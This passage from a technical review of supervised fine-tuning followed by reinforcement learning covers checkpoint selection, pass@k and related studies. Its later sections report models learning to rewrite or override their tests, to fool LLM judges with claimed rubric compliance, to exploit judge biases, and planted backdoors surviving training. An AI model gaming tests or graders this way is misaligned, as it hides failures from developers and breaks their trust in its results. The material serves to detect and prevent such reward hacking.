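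RL helped Llama on the changed rule only when RL training started from a checkpoint between 420 and 1,200, where the model answered roughly 40% to 80% of ordinary hands correctly. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the balance of rewards, since PPO learns poorly when nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. They repeated the experiment on Qwen with GRPO at 16 checkpoints. The table shows accuracy in percent at six of them.

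| SFT checkpoint | Ordinary rule, before RL | Ordinary rule, after RL | Changed rule, before RL | Changed rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 400 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 | 63.2 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| 1,200 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 17.5 | 12.0 |
| 1,500 | 61.1 | 67.5 | 14.1 | 7.7 |

Starting RL from any of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100 improved accuracy on the changed rule, and starting from any of the eight outside that range lowered it. Each difference is only a few hands, but such a regular pattern is unlikely to be chance. The checkpoints that improved had about 32% to 57% accuracy on ordinary hands before RL. Starting at 61% lowered accuracy on the changed rule, even though 61% is well inside the range that worked for Llama, so these percentages are poor fixed thresholds for other models.

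The best accuracy on the changed rule after RL, 19.7%, only equals what Qwen scored at checkpoint 100 without RL. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mostly restores an ability that SFT has damaged and rarely exceeds the early peak. That is true for the changed rule, but RL from checkpoint 800 still produced a better model than the one at checkpoint 100. It had the same accuracy on the changed rule and more than twice the accuracy on the ordinary rule, where Qwen solved only a fifth of the hands at checkpoint 100.

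It's less clear that RL corrected the misapplied rule. At checkpoint 100, Qwen did about equally well under both rules. At checkpoint 800, it did 32 points worse under the changed rule than under the ordinary rule before RL, and 28 points worse after. Some gap is expected because the changed hands involve larger numbers. But RL rewarded the model only under the ordinary rule, so training did not directly penalize the error.

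Jin and colleagues also tried a more realistic training sequence. They applied SFT on Open-R1, a public collection of mathematical reasoning, and then RL with DAPO on mathematics problems. They then tested Qwen-2.5-7B on six benchmarks outside the training data.

| Test | Best checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | 61.37 | 52.13 | 52.31 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 66.96 | 59.50 | 65.20 |
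| Safety | 74.50 | 70.10 | 72.90 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.93 | 32.80 | 33.92 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 67.14 | 65.71 | 71.43 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in many subjects) | 27.65 | 26.42 | 32.10 |
| Average | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |

On average, RL recovered 3.5 of the 4.2 points the 7B model had lost. Recovery was much weaker for the 3B model, whose average fell from 46.36 to 41.98 and rose only to 43.57 after RL. Recovery also varied widely across benchmarks. RL recovered almost none of the loss in instruction following, and the 7B model's average recovered partly because its scores on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA rose above their starting values.

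The "best checkpoint" in this experiment appears to be the base model, because its scores match those Jin and colleagues report elsewhere for the model before any training. So the experiment is good evidence that SFT can damage other abilities and that RL can repair some of the damage, but not that those abilities first improve during SFT, as they did in the card game.

### Rotation of the weights

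To find out what SFT damages inside the model, Jin and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of V are the matrix's input directions, and the columns of U are the matching output directions. The diagonal entries of Σ, called singular values, measure how much the matrix stretches each input direction. Fine-tuning changed the singular values by no more than about 0.005, but it rotated the directions.

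Putting the singular values from the best early checkpoint into the final SFT model barely affected performance on either rule, but restoring that checkpoint's singular directions had a large effect. In Llama, restoring the directions in the first ten or last five layers recovered accuracy on the changed rule. Qwen was much less sensitive to these changes.

This goes beyond correlation, because the experimenters changed the weights and measured the result. But it says less about the cause than it may seem to. When training changes a matrix by a small amount ΔW, each singular value changes by about

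$$\delta\sigma_i \approx u_i^\top\, \Delta W\, v_i$$

which is a single number for each direction. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, 4,096 numbers describe the change in the singular values, and nearly 16.8 million others describe rotation. Almost any small update will therefore look like rotation, whether it does harm or not. Restoring the old directions undoes nearly everything SFT did to the matrix, so it is no surprise that this has the larger effect.

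The amount of rotation also doesn't show whether a model has forgotten or recovered. In the layer that Jin and colleagues plot, the angles between the base model's directions and the trained model's were nearly the same after SFT and after RL. Rotation and forgetting could both simply increase with more training.

A better test is to prevent some of the rotation and see whether the model forgets less. Jin and colleagues did this by removing the part of each SFT update that affected the strongest directions. Over 12 checkpoints, accuracy on the changed rule averaged 1.6 points higher than with standard SFT, and accuracy on the ordinary rule was about the same. This modestly supports a causal role for rotation, though removing part of each update may also have helped just by making the updates smaller. Jin and colleagues call the method preliminary.

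### How often RL will see a right answer

The useful range has a lower end because RL can reinforce a right answer only if it appears in a rollout. If the model has a 1% chance of giving the right answer, that answer appears in about 7.7% of groups of eight rollouts. If further SFT lowers the chance to 0.1%, the answer appears in about 0.8% of groups, so RL has about a tenth as many chances to reinforce it. A test that samples one answer per question would barely show the change.

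Checkpoints with the same average score can differ in these probabilities. Suppose two checkpoints both score 10%. One always answers the same tenth of the prompts correctly and always fails on the rest, so the answers in each group are either all right or all wrong, and the model learns nothing from GRPO. The other has a 10% chance of answering each prompt correctly, so about 57% of its groups contain both right and wrong answers. A developer can distinguish them with pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. At k = 64, the first checkpoint still scores 10% and the second scores 99.9%.

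### Better predictors than the SFT score

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether pass@k predicts the result of RL. They trained hundreds of models with SFT followed by GRPO and scored them on seven mathematics tests. In one group of models based on Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

Repeating the training data keeps raising the SFT score after it stops helping RL. Models trained on the same data for eight epochs scored higher after SFT than models trained for two, but lower after RL. Short examples had a similar effect. The model learns them quickly because they are closer to what it already writes, but it then gains less from RL. SFT substantially raised Qwen3-4B's score, but the more epochs it ran, the worse the result after RL.

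Kang and colleagues compared the SFT score with two other measures, pass@64 and the loss on held-out SFT examples. The table shows how well each measure predicted the models' ranking after RL, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

| What differed between the models | Starting model | SFT score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
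| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | n/a | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | n/a | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is cheap to compute, but it can't fairly compare models trained on different datasets, because each dataset has its own held-out examples. Pass@64 needs many samples. If c of n sampled answers to a question are right, the estimate is

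$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With two right answers in 256 samples, pass@1 is 0.8% and pass@64 is about 44%.

These rankings are impressive, but they cover two models, one RL method and only mathematics. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of the comparison because its scores after RL were so similar. A developer repairing a specific error also has to choose the test questions carefully. In GeneralPoints, for example, the held-out loss under the ordinary rule would not have revealed the error. Pass@64 is almost useless for a question with four possible answers, because a model that guesses will almost always be right at least once in 64 attempts.

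Later work by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), *When RL Fails after SFT*, supports the general point. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model for either two or 32 passes through a mathematics dataset. On MATH-500, the longer training raised single-attempt accuracy slightly, from 15.2% to 15.8%, but lowered accuracy over several attempts from 30.5% to 27.0%. RL then improved the overtrained model less. They made such a model easier to improve with RL by averaging its weights with the base model's and resetting the neurons most responsible for its overconfidence, which may be useful when no earlier checkpoint survives.

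*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) trained a 30B model to run code while solving mathematics problems and started RL after one, eight and 16 passes of SFT. Only the run that started after eight passes remained stable. After one pass, the model called the tool often but badly, and RL reinforced those habits. After 16 passes, the model scored higher on single attempts than it had after eight, but RL training still collapsed.

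The choice of checkpoint may hardly matter if RL does not follow. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compared ways of choosing a checkpoint across 60 SFT runs in mathematics. Choosing by testing the model's answers gave results 0.71 points better than choosing by held-out loss, but the study could not establish that it was better than keeping the last checkpoint.

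### Whether to use SFT at all

A developer could avoid the harm from SFT by starting RL from the base model. Chen and colleagues' experiments on "pseudo reasoning paths" seemed to support this, because GRPO gave vision-language models better results without SFT. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. The table gives average accuracy on four visual mathematics tests.

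| Model | No training | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 |

SFT before GRPO helped every model, but it helped the strongest one least. When DAPO replaced GRPO, SFT added 7.0 points for the weakest model and nothing for the strongest. This makes sense, since a strong model already produces correct answers for RL to reinforce. SFT on 2,000 examples gave results comparable to GRPO on 20,000. When GRPO ran without SFT on the strongest model, the training reward kept rising after accuracy on new problems had started to fall, but SFT beforehand reduced this mismatch.

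The two studies probably reached different conclusions because they used different SFT data. Chen and colleagues used reasoning from a text-only model working from descriptions of the images. Yu and colleagues used checked answers from larger models of the same Qwen family, which took the images as input. When Yu and colleagues switched to examples from more varied sources, SFT damaged other abilities more.

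Software bugs may also have made SFT look worse than it is. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found two bugs in widely used training programs, one of which silently discarded most of the training signal in some configurations. Fixing both raised the average score of a fine-tuned 7B model from 48.3 to 54.0. With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by RL beat all the published methods in their comparison that mix SFT and RL in a single stage. With Llama 3.1 8B, RL after SFT started at a reward of about 60%, while the mixed methods started near zero.

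Starting RL without SFT also has risks. Jin and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen-2.5-7B for 400 steps without SFT. The model's score on AMC, a mathematics competition, rose by about one point, but its safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5 and its GPQA score from 33.9 to 15.2. Some smaller models have collapsed when RL began without a warm start.

The content of the SFT examples can matter more than whether the model has had SFT. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, prepared Llama 3.2 3B for RL under three difficult conditions: only eight training problems, wrong answer keys for 70% of the problems, or rewards based on the majority vote of the model's own answers. They used the same 43,500 mathematics prompts for two kinds of SFT, one on full reasoning and the other on only the final written solution.

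After SFT on full reasoning, the base model made modest gains from reinforcement learning with eight problems or majority voting, but none with faulty answer keys. After SFT on solutions alone, it made no gains in any of these three conditions. The best results in all three came from continuing to pretrain the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematics before fine-tuning it on full reasoning. The reasoning examples contained almost four times as many tokens as the solutions, so the comparison did not fully separate the effect of their content from that of the number of tokens.

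Rahman and colleagues' results also show a weakness in judging a checkpoint by the variety of its answers. When trained on eight problems, an instruction-tuned version of Llama reached its maximum reward in 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Llama's answers were more varied, but a model acting as judge found that Llama's reasoning supported its right answers much less often than Qwen's did. Pass@k has the same weakness because it counts a right answer however the model reached it. A developer should therefore check the reasoning in a sample of right answers before trusting a high pass@k.

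### Failures that RL leaves in place

RL may not correct some of the starting model's failures, even when that model produces enough right answers. *Where RL Breaks* (Wang and Chen, 2026) searched the rollouts of RL-trained models for short phrases that predicted a wrong answer. For OLMo2-1B trained on grade-school mathematics, these included "Let's recheck" and "there's a mistake". Only 5.6% of the rollouts containing "Let's recheck" ended in a right answer.

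For that model, Wang and Chen tracked 66 such phrases through training. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.2% to 47%, but the share of rollouts containing a failure phrase stayed between 5% and 7%. Late in training, rollouts with one of the phrases were right 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the others. The model could often solve the problem, since another of the five rollouts was correct for 46% of the affected prompts.

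The phrases mark failures but do not necessarily cause them, because a model may write "Let's recheck" after its reasoning has already gone wrong. In stronger models, the phrases often named a particular operation, such as "the inverse of A", which suggests a missing skill rather than a bad habit. RL in this study started from base models, so these errors came from pretraining, not SFT. But the difficulty for RL is the same in either case, because the model learns how to continue from such a point only when one of its own rollouts succeeds there.

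Wang and Chen therefore changed the starting model. They searched OLMo2's pretraining data for passages containing the failure phrases, collected 35 million tokens of text around the matches, continued pretraining the model on that text and repeated the same RL. They also pretrained a control model on the same amount of text, found by searching for neutral phrases such as "step 1".

The targeted text beat the control in 10 of 11 settings, but the gains were small. When the extra training came before midtraining, OLMo2-1B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 38.2% with the targeted text, 36.2% with the control text and 37.4% with neither. These are averages of three runs, and single runs varied by about one point. When the extra training came after midtraining, the corresponding figures were 60.6%, 60.0% and 59.3%. Before RL, Qwen3-4B averaged 37.5% on eight reasoning tests with no extra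 text and 40.5% with 35 million tokens, but only 18.8% with a billion.

The repair worked much better for missing skills than for empty checks. In Qwen3-4B, none of the 56 rollouts containing "the inverse of A" were correct before the repair, while about half of 2,219 were correct after it. The change is large, although the 56 rollouts may have come from only a handful of problems. In OLMo2-1B, the number of rollouts containing "Let's recheck" rose from 591 to 2,166, but their success rate rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%, so the model had learned to announce checks more often without checking better.

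### A rule for choosing

A reasonable rule is to start from the earliest checkpoint that reliably follows the answer format and produces both right and wrong answers to most training prompts, unless a later checkpoint has clearly higher pass@k on cases that expose the error.

To choose a checkpoint, the developer saves checkpoints often, especially early in SFT, and includes the base model as a candidate. For each candidate, the developer samples at least 64 answers per question on ordinary cases and on cases that expose the error, such as hands with changed card values. If the possible answers form a short list, the developer must compare the success rate with that of guessing. The developer also runs a small test of other abilities, such as instruction following, to detect damage that RL may not repair.

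If none of the candidate checkpoints produces right answers on the cases that expose the error, the developer should improve the starting model before beginning RL. More SFT is suitable when the model lacks the required format or a way to solve the problem, preferably with examples from a closely related model that had access to the same information. If an earlier checkpoint did produce right answers, returning to it takes less compute than training the current model to produce them again.

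When the measures disagree, it is worth running RL from two or three candidates and comparing the results on cases that expose the error. The runs must be long enough for a model that starts with low reward to catch up. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model that began with a quarter of the other's reward finished well ahead. The comparison should also include the best SFT checkpoint without RL, because it may already be good enough.

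## When reinforcement learning leaves the error in place or strengthens it

RL corrects only errors that lower the reward. An error that does not affect the reward can persist through any amount of training, and RL strengthens an error that raises it. Both can happen even when the verifier is nearly always right or the average reward is rising steadily.

### How a rare error grows

Suppose a coding model sometimes rewrites the test for its program so that any program passes. If it does this in one of eight rollouts, GRPO assigns the following advantages, depending on how the other seven turn out.

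| The seven honest attempts | Advantage of the cheat | Average advantage of the honest attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 0 | 0 |
| Three right, four wrong | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| All wrong | +2.65 | −0.38 |

Training never discourages the cheat, and it encourages cheating most on problems the model cannot solve. By contrast, a needless disclaimer that appears equally often in right and wrong answers has an average advantage of zero, so RL does not train the model to drop it.

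A rewarded error grows slowly at first. By the formula given earlier for a single RL step, the probability q of a behaviour with average reward r_B changes in proportion to q(r_B − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward over all behaviours. Suppose cheating always passes and honest attempts pass 30% of the time. At q = 1%, q(r_B − r̄) is 0.01 × (1 − 0.307), or about 0.007. At q = 50%, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.65), or 0.175, about 25 times as large. Cheating can therefore stay rare for hundreds of steps and then spread quickly.

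### Cheating examples in the SFT data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small task in which cheating can be measured exactly. The model receives some numbers, a target and two files. One file contains the puzzle, with a blank for an expression that reaches the target, and the other contains the test. The model returns both files, so it can edit either. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target and uses each original number once. Training used the proxy reward and a basic format reward, and the true reward was used only to measure cheating.

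They first ran GRPO on eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, without any SFT on the task. Six improved at the puzzle and did not learn to cheat. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The 3B model ended up cheating on about 60% of problems, always by changing the target. For example, given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it found an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to 175.

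Next, they tested the effect of SFT on the models that had not cheated. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to filter such data. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats. When o4-mini failed to find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the test without being asked to.

After SFT, the models still almost never cheated. During RL, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of problems when it gave its most likely answer and on 85.0% when Khalifa and colleagues sampled its answers. It nearly always overrode the test, as o4-mini had done. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

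Khalifa and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed and varied the share of cheating examples. They fine-tuned three 3B models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Cheating started earlier when the share was larger. Llama 3.2 3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% with all three sets. With 5% cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%; with the larger shares, both reached between 45% and 52%.

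Comparing these runs with the earlier ones suggests that the share of cheats matters more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B cheated far more after training on 100 cheats among 2,000 examples than after training on nearly 200 among 15,599. Qwen2.5-3B cheated less after SFT on any of the three sets than without SFT, so the honest examples may have reduced its cheating.

Cheating also spread to other tasks. On the HumanEval programming problems, each model saw some of the tests, and another model checked its solutions for ones that merely copied the expected outputs. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that did this rose over SFT and RL from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their training had not included copying expected outputs, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit a test file.

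Removing the cheating examples before SFT worked best. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then hardly cheated during RL, and its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any variant. Telling the model not to modify the test also reduced cheating, but with the stricter wording the true reward fell to zero. Subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward when a cheat was detected kept cheating below 20% while honest performance continued to improve.

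Such a partial penalty can have no effect under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one rollout cheats and gets a reward of 0.25 while seven fail without cheating, the cheating rollout's advantage is +2.65, the same as with a reward of 1. The penalty helps only when the group also contains a rollout that succeeds without cheating. With one such success, one cheating rollout at 0.25 and six failures, the success gets an advantage of +2.56 and the cheating rollout +0.28, whereas without the penalty both would get +1.73. Giving detected cheating no more reward than a failure without cheating is safer.

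### Answers that claim to meet the criteria

For open-ended questions, developers often replace the verifier with a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) and have a language model judge which criteria an answer meets. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that SFT can prepare a model to fool such a judge. Their SFT examples came from a larger model that saw the rubric and was told to maximize the score without mentioning the rubric.

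They compared this with on-policy distillation, in which the smaller model writes the answer and learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. The larger model is again given the rubric. They then trained both versions with RL on the rubric score. These were the results after 600 steps on science questions:

| Preparation for RL | Answers flagged for claiming compliance | Original score | Score after regrading |
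|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The same judge regraded the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for mere claims and to quote the text that met each content criterion. One flagged answer was supposed to derive a formula in statistical physics. It included claims that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria, but no derivation. The judge had given it full marks, while an answer with actual formulas got 0.648.

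The failure also weakened the training signal. After SFT and 600 steps of RL, all eight answers received full rubric marks in 41.2% of groups, so their scores no longer separated good answers from empty ones.

Removing the instruction to maximize the score did not solve the problem. In a second run, the larger model wrote complete answers using the rubric. After RL, the smaller model more often wrote outlines containing the instruction to "provide a quantitative example" but no example. A rule for detecting such outlines flagged 42.6% of answers by step 896, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

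Regrading only the flagged answers could miss subtler tricks in either model. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues had a different judge strictly grade every held-out answer. The 7B models scored 0.815 after SFT and RL and 0.829 after distillation and RL, a much smaller difference. SFT before RL therefore does not always lead to empty answers, and the outcome probably depends on how far the run has gone.

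### When training on other prompts suppresses cheating

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers an explanation for why verifier errors do not always lead to more cheating. All prompts update the same weights, so when the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer on one prompt, the model becomes more likely to give that answer on others, and less likely when the verifier rejects it.

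The balance is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose the verifier accepts the wrong answer on a fraction u of prompts, the model gives that answer equally often on all of them, and the model's overall pass rate is V. Each accepting prompt pushes the answer up in proportion to 1 − V, and each rejecting prompt pushes it down in proportion to V. The net push is

$$u(1 - V) - (1 - u)V = u - V$$

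When the pass rate is 50%, a trick that works on 10% of prompts gets an update of −0.4 and becomes less common, while one that works on 80% gets +0.3 and becomes more common. If the pass rate later reaches 90%, the update for the second trick falls to −0.1, and it becomes less common too. In a real model, u, the share of prompts on which the trick works, has to be weighted toward the prompts where the model tends to produce the wrong answer.

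Li and colleagues tested how RL affects wrong answers that a verifier accepts, using a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model was trained on 64 multiplication problems, and the verifier accepted one wrong answer to each. Before RL, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers. RL lowered that share to 2.5% when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share after RL averaged 16.0% and varied widely between runs. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the result no longer depended on how many problems a wrong answer was accepted for.

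At three times the learning rate, the share for the universal wrong answer rose by 60 percentage points, and at the highest rates even wrong answers that worked on only one problem spread. A strong KL penalty held the share near its starting value, but it also prevented RL from suppressing the rare tricks and, in that setting, lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

This affects which verifier errors a developer should fix first. Li and colleagues compared two patches that removed equally many wrongly accepted answers. Accuracy after RL was 98.7% when the patch removed the universal error and 90.9% when it removed scattered errors. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

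The theory may also explain why some studies of faulty verifiers find little harm. A program that overrides its own test works on every problem in Countdown-Code, while exploiting a gap in one problem's tests works only on that problem. But Li and colleagues have not tested this on a language model, and they planted the wrong answers themselves.

Deliberately planted behaviours can persist in a similar way. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports that Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training made models better at recognising when to misbehave instead of removing the behaviour. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary RL can make a planted behaviour common even if it almost never appeared before.

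### Side effects of rewarding only accuracy

Even with a perfect verifier, a reward for correct final answers does not penalize false intermediate statements, bluffing, or errors that are hard to spot.

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) reports that models make more false claims after training for reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no large-scale RL for reasoning. R1 was also less accurate than V3 at judging which of two answers was factually correct (51.8% compared with 70.6%). However, some of the paper's most dramatic comparisons provide little evidence about RL. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored only 6.9% on TruthfulQA, but it learned its reasoning through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

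Li and Ng's remedy checks each sentence of the reasoning against a source text. Training then lowers the probability of sentences the source contradicts in successful rollouts and raises the probability of sentences it supports in failed ones. The method raised the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500, and it did better than plain GRPO on the same data. It needs a reliable source for each factual question, which Li and Ng took from Wikipedia.

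The evidence on abstention is also mixed. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts the factual questions that models left unanswered. The question sets differ between rows.

| Model family | Before reasoning training | After SFT on reasoning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
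| DeepSeek | 480 | n/a | 81 |

In both Qwen families, nearly all of the drop occurred during SFT. RL then left the new behavior in place, as expected when the reward penalizes a wrong guess no more than a refusal. In the DeepSeek comparison, the later model was also more accurate on questions that both models attempted, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy better.

RL can suppress refusals by itself. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that standard RL could cut refusal rates by more than 80%, so that models confidently answered mathematics problems that lacked necessary information. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the models' tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) goes further by rewarding the model for explaining what information is missing.

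RL that rewards only accuracy can leave errors in image descriptions that people find harder to notice. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) showed ten people 100 false image descriptions from each of three versions of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, without telling them which version had written each one. The participants recognised 70% of the original model's errors but only 60% of the errors left after RL with DAPO.

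The model trained with DAPO also made fewer errors, answering 77.3% of the researchers' questions about images correctly, compared with 60.7% for the original model. If people detected errors on those questions at the same rates, they would miss errors in about 9% of the trained model's answers, compared with about 12% of the original model's. They would still catch a smaller share of the trained model's errors.

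To correct this, Pang and colleagues penalised wrong answers more heavily on questions that people had found difficult to check. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, because dividing would have cancelled the extra weight, just as it can cancel the partial penalty for cheating. People then recognised 77.2% of the remaining errors, and accuracy rose slightly, to 79.0%.

### Signs to watch for during training

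The most direct warning sign is a growing gap between the training reward and a stricter measure of success. In coding experiments by Beigi and colleagues, the share of programs that passed the flawed training tests climbed to 86%, while the share that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Running the complete tests on a small sample of rollouts at regular intervals would have revealed the problem. If no stricter check exists, accuracy on new problems can serve instead. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports runs in which training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy stagnated.

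KL divergence from the starting model is a poor way to detect harmful shortcuts, because a shortcut may barely increase it. For example, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a model can adopt a flattering tone with little increase in KL divergence.

It also helps to read the highest-scoring answers and count any phrases or actions that become common in them. A sudden rise in groups where every answer gets full marks is also worth checking, because the model may have either mastered the task or found a shortcut. Refusals and confidence should each be plotted separately, and Tu and colleagues suggest considering stopping training early if confidence becomes less reliable, even if the reward is still rising.

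Some shortcuts take much longer to appear than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for particular words or for self-praise, and trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the other two it did not, probably because the rewarded behaviour was too rare for the model to discover.

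Exploitation began earlier when the shortcut already tended to accompany good answers. In the first 60 steps of the instruction-following runs, the odds of finding the favoured words were 1.09 times as high in good answers as in others, and exploitation began at step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53, and exploitation began at step 478. A developer can calculate this ratio for a suspected shortcut from early rollouts. If the ratio is low, seeing no exploitation in the first hundred steps is weak evidence that it won't start later.

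Questioning the model can give an earlier warning. Beigi and colleagues showed checkpoints a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit them. The quality of the answers predicted later cheating even when cheating was still rare. When they switched to a reward based on the complete tests, visible cheating declined, but the model could still explain the exploits and quickly resumed cheating once they restored the flawed tests. After fixing a verifier, a developer should therefore restart from a checkpoint well before the gap in scores appeared, because the model may have learned how to cheat before it started cheating.

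## Whether repairs carry over to changed rules and new problems

A training run can end with a high reward and no sign of cheating, yet have corrected errors only on the cases it trained on. To check for this, developers test the model on cases increasingly different from the training cases. For example, if a model trained on GeneralPoints with kings worth 10, a developer may want to know whether it reads card values from the prompt.

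| Test | Example | How a model could pass without reading the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cases | A hand from the training set | By recalling the equation |
| New cases of the same form | A new hand, with kings still worth 10 | By always counting kings as 10 |
| Reworded cases | The same hand and rule in different sentences | By always counting kings as 10 |
| A changed rule | Kings worth 13 | By having learned that value too, if training included it |
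| Another subject | A physics problem that redefines a unit | By having had the skill before training |

A model can pass the first test just by memorising answers. Passing the second test rules this out only if the new cases did not appear in training, which is hard to guarantee in a small game. Passing the third test shows that the model does not depend on the exact wording. Only changing the rule tests whether the model uses it, and even then the model may fail because of an arithmetic mistake.

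When a test covers a different subject from the training, the score before training matters as much as the score after it. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure whether training preserved old abilities rather than whether the model can now handle new kinds of problems.

### The original experiments

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from Chu and colleagues. They first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on each task with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either RL or more SFT, using equal amounts of computation. Besides GeneralPoints, they used V-IRL, a navigation task built on real street views. The model follows written directions through a city and decides at each point whether to turn, go forward or stop. In training, it names turns by compass direction, such as "northeast", but in the changed test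 it has to use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right".

Both tasks have a text version and a version with images. These are the results under the changed rules, in percent:

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

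RL raised all four scores and SFT lowered all four. But "generalizes" overstates the result for a model that still fails 85% of hands under the changed rules. The V-IRL figures also measure accuracy on single steps rather than whole routes. At 45% per step, a model would complete a ten-step route about 0.03% of the time, and in the image version neither method completed more than 1% of routes. The test routes came from the same collection of 1,000 New York routes as the training data, so only the names of the turns were certain to be new.

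The fault behind SFT's collapse on V-IRL may have been smaller than the collapse suggests. The routes that Chu and colleagues print begin with a turn, and an episode ends after two failed attempts. A model that kept writing "north" where the prompt required "left" would therefore fail at the first step and never reach the steps that only required going forward.

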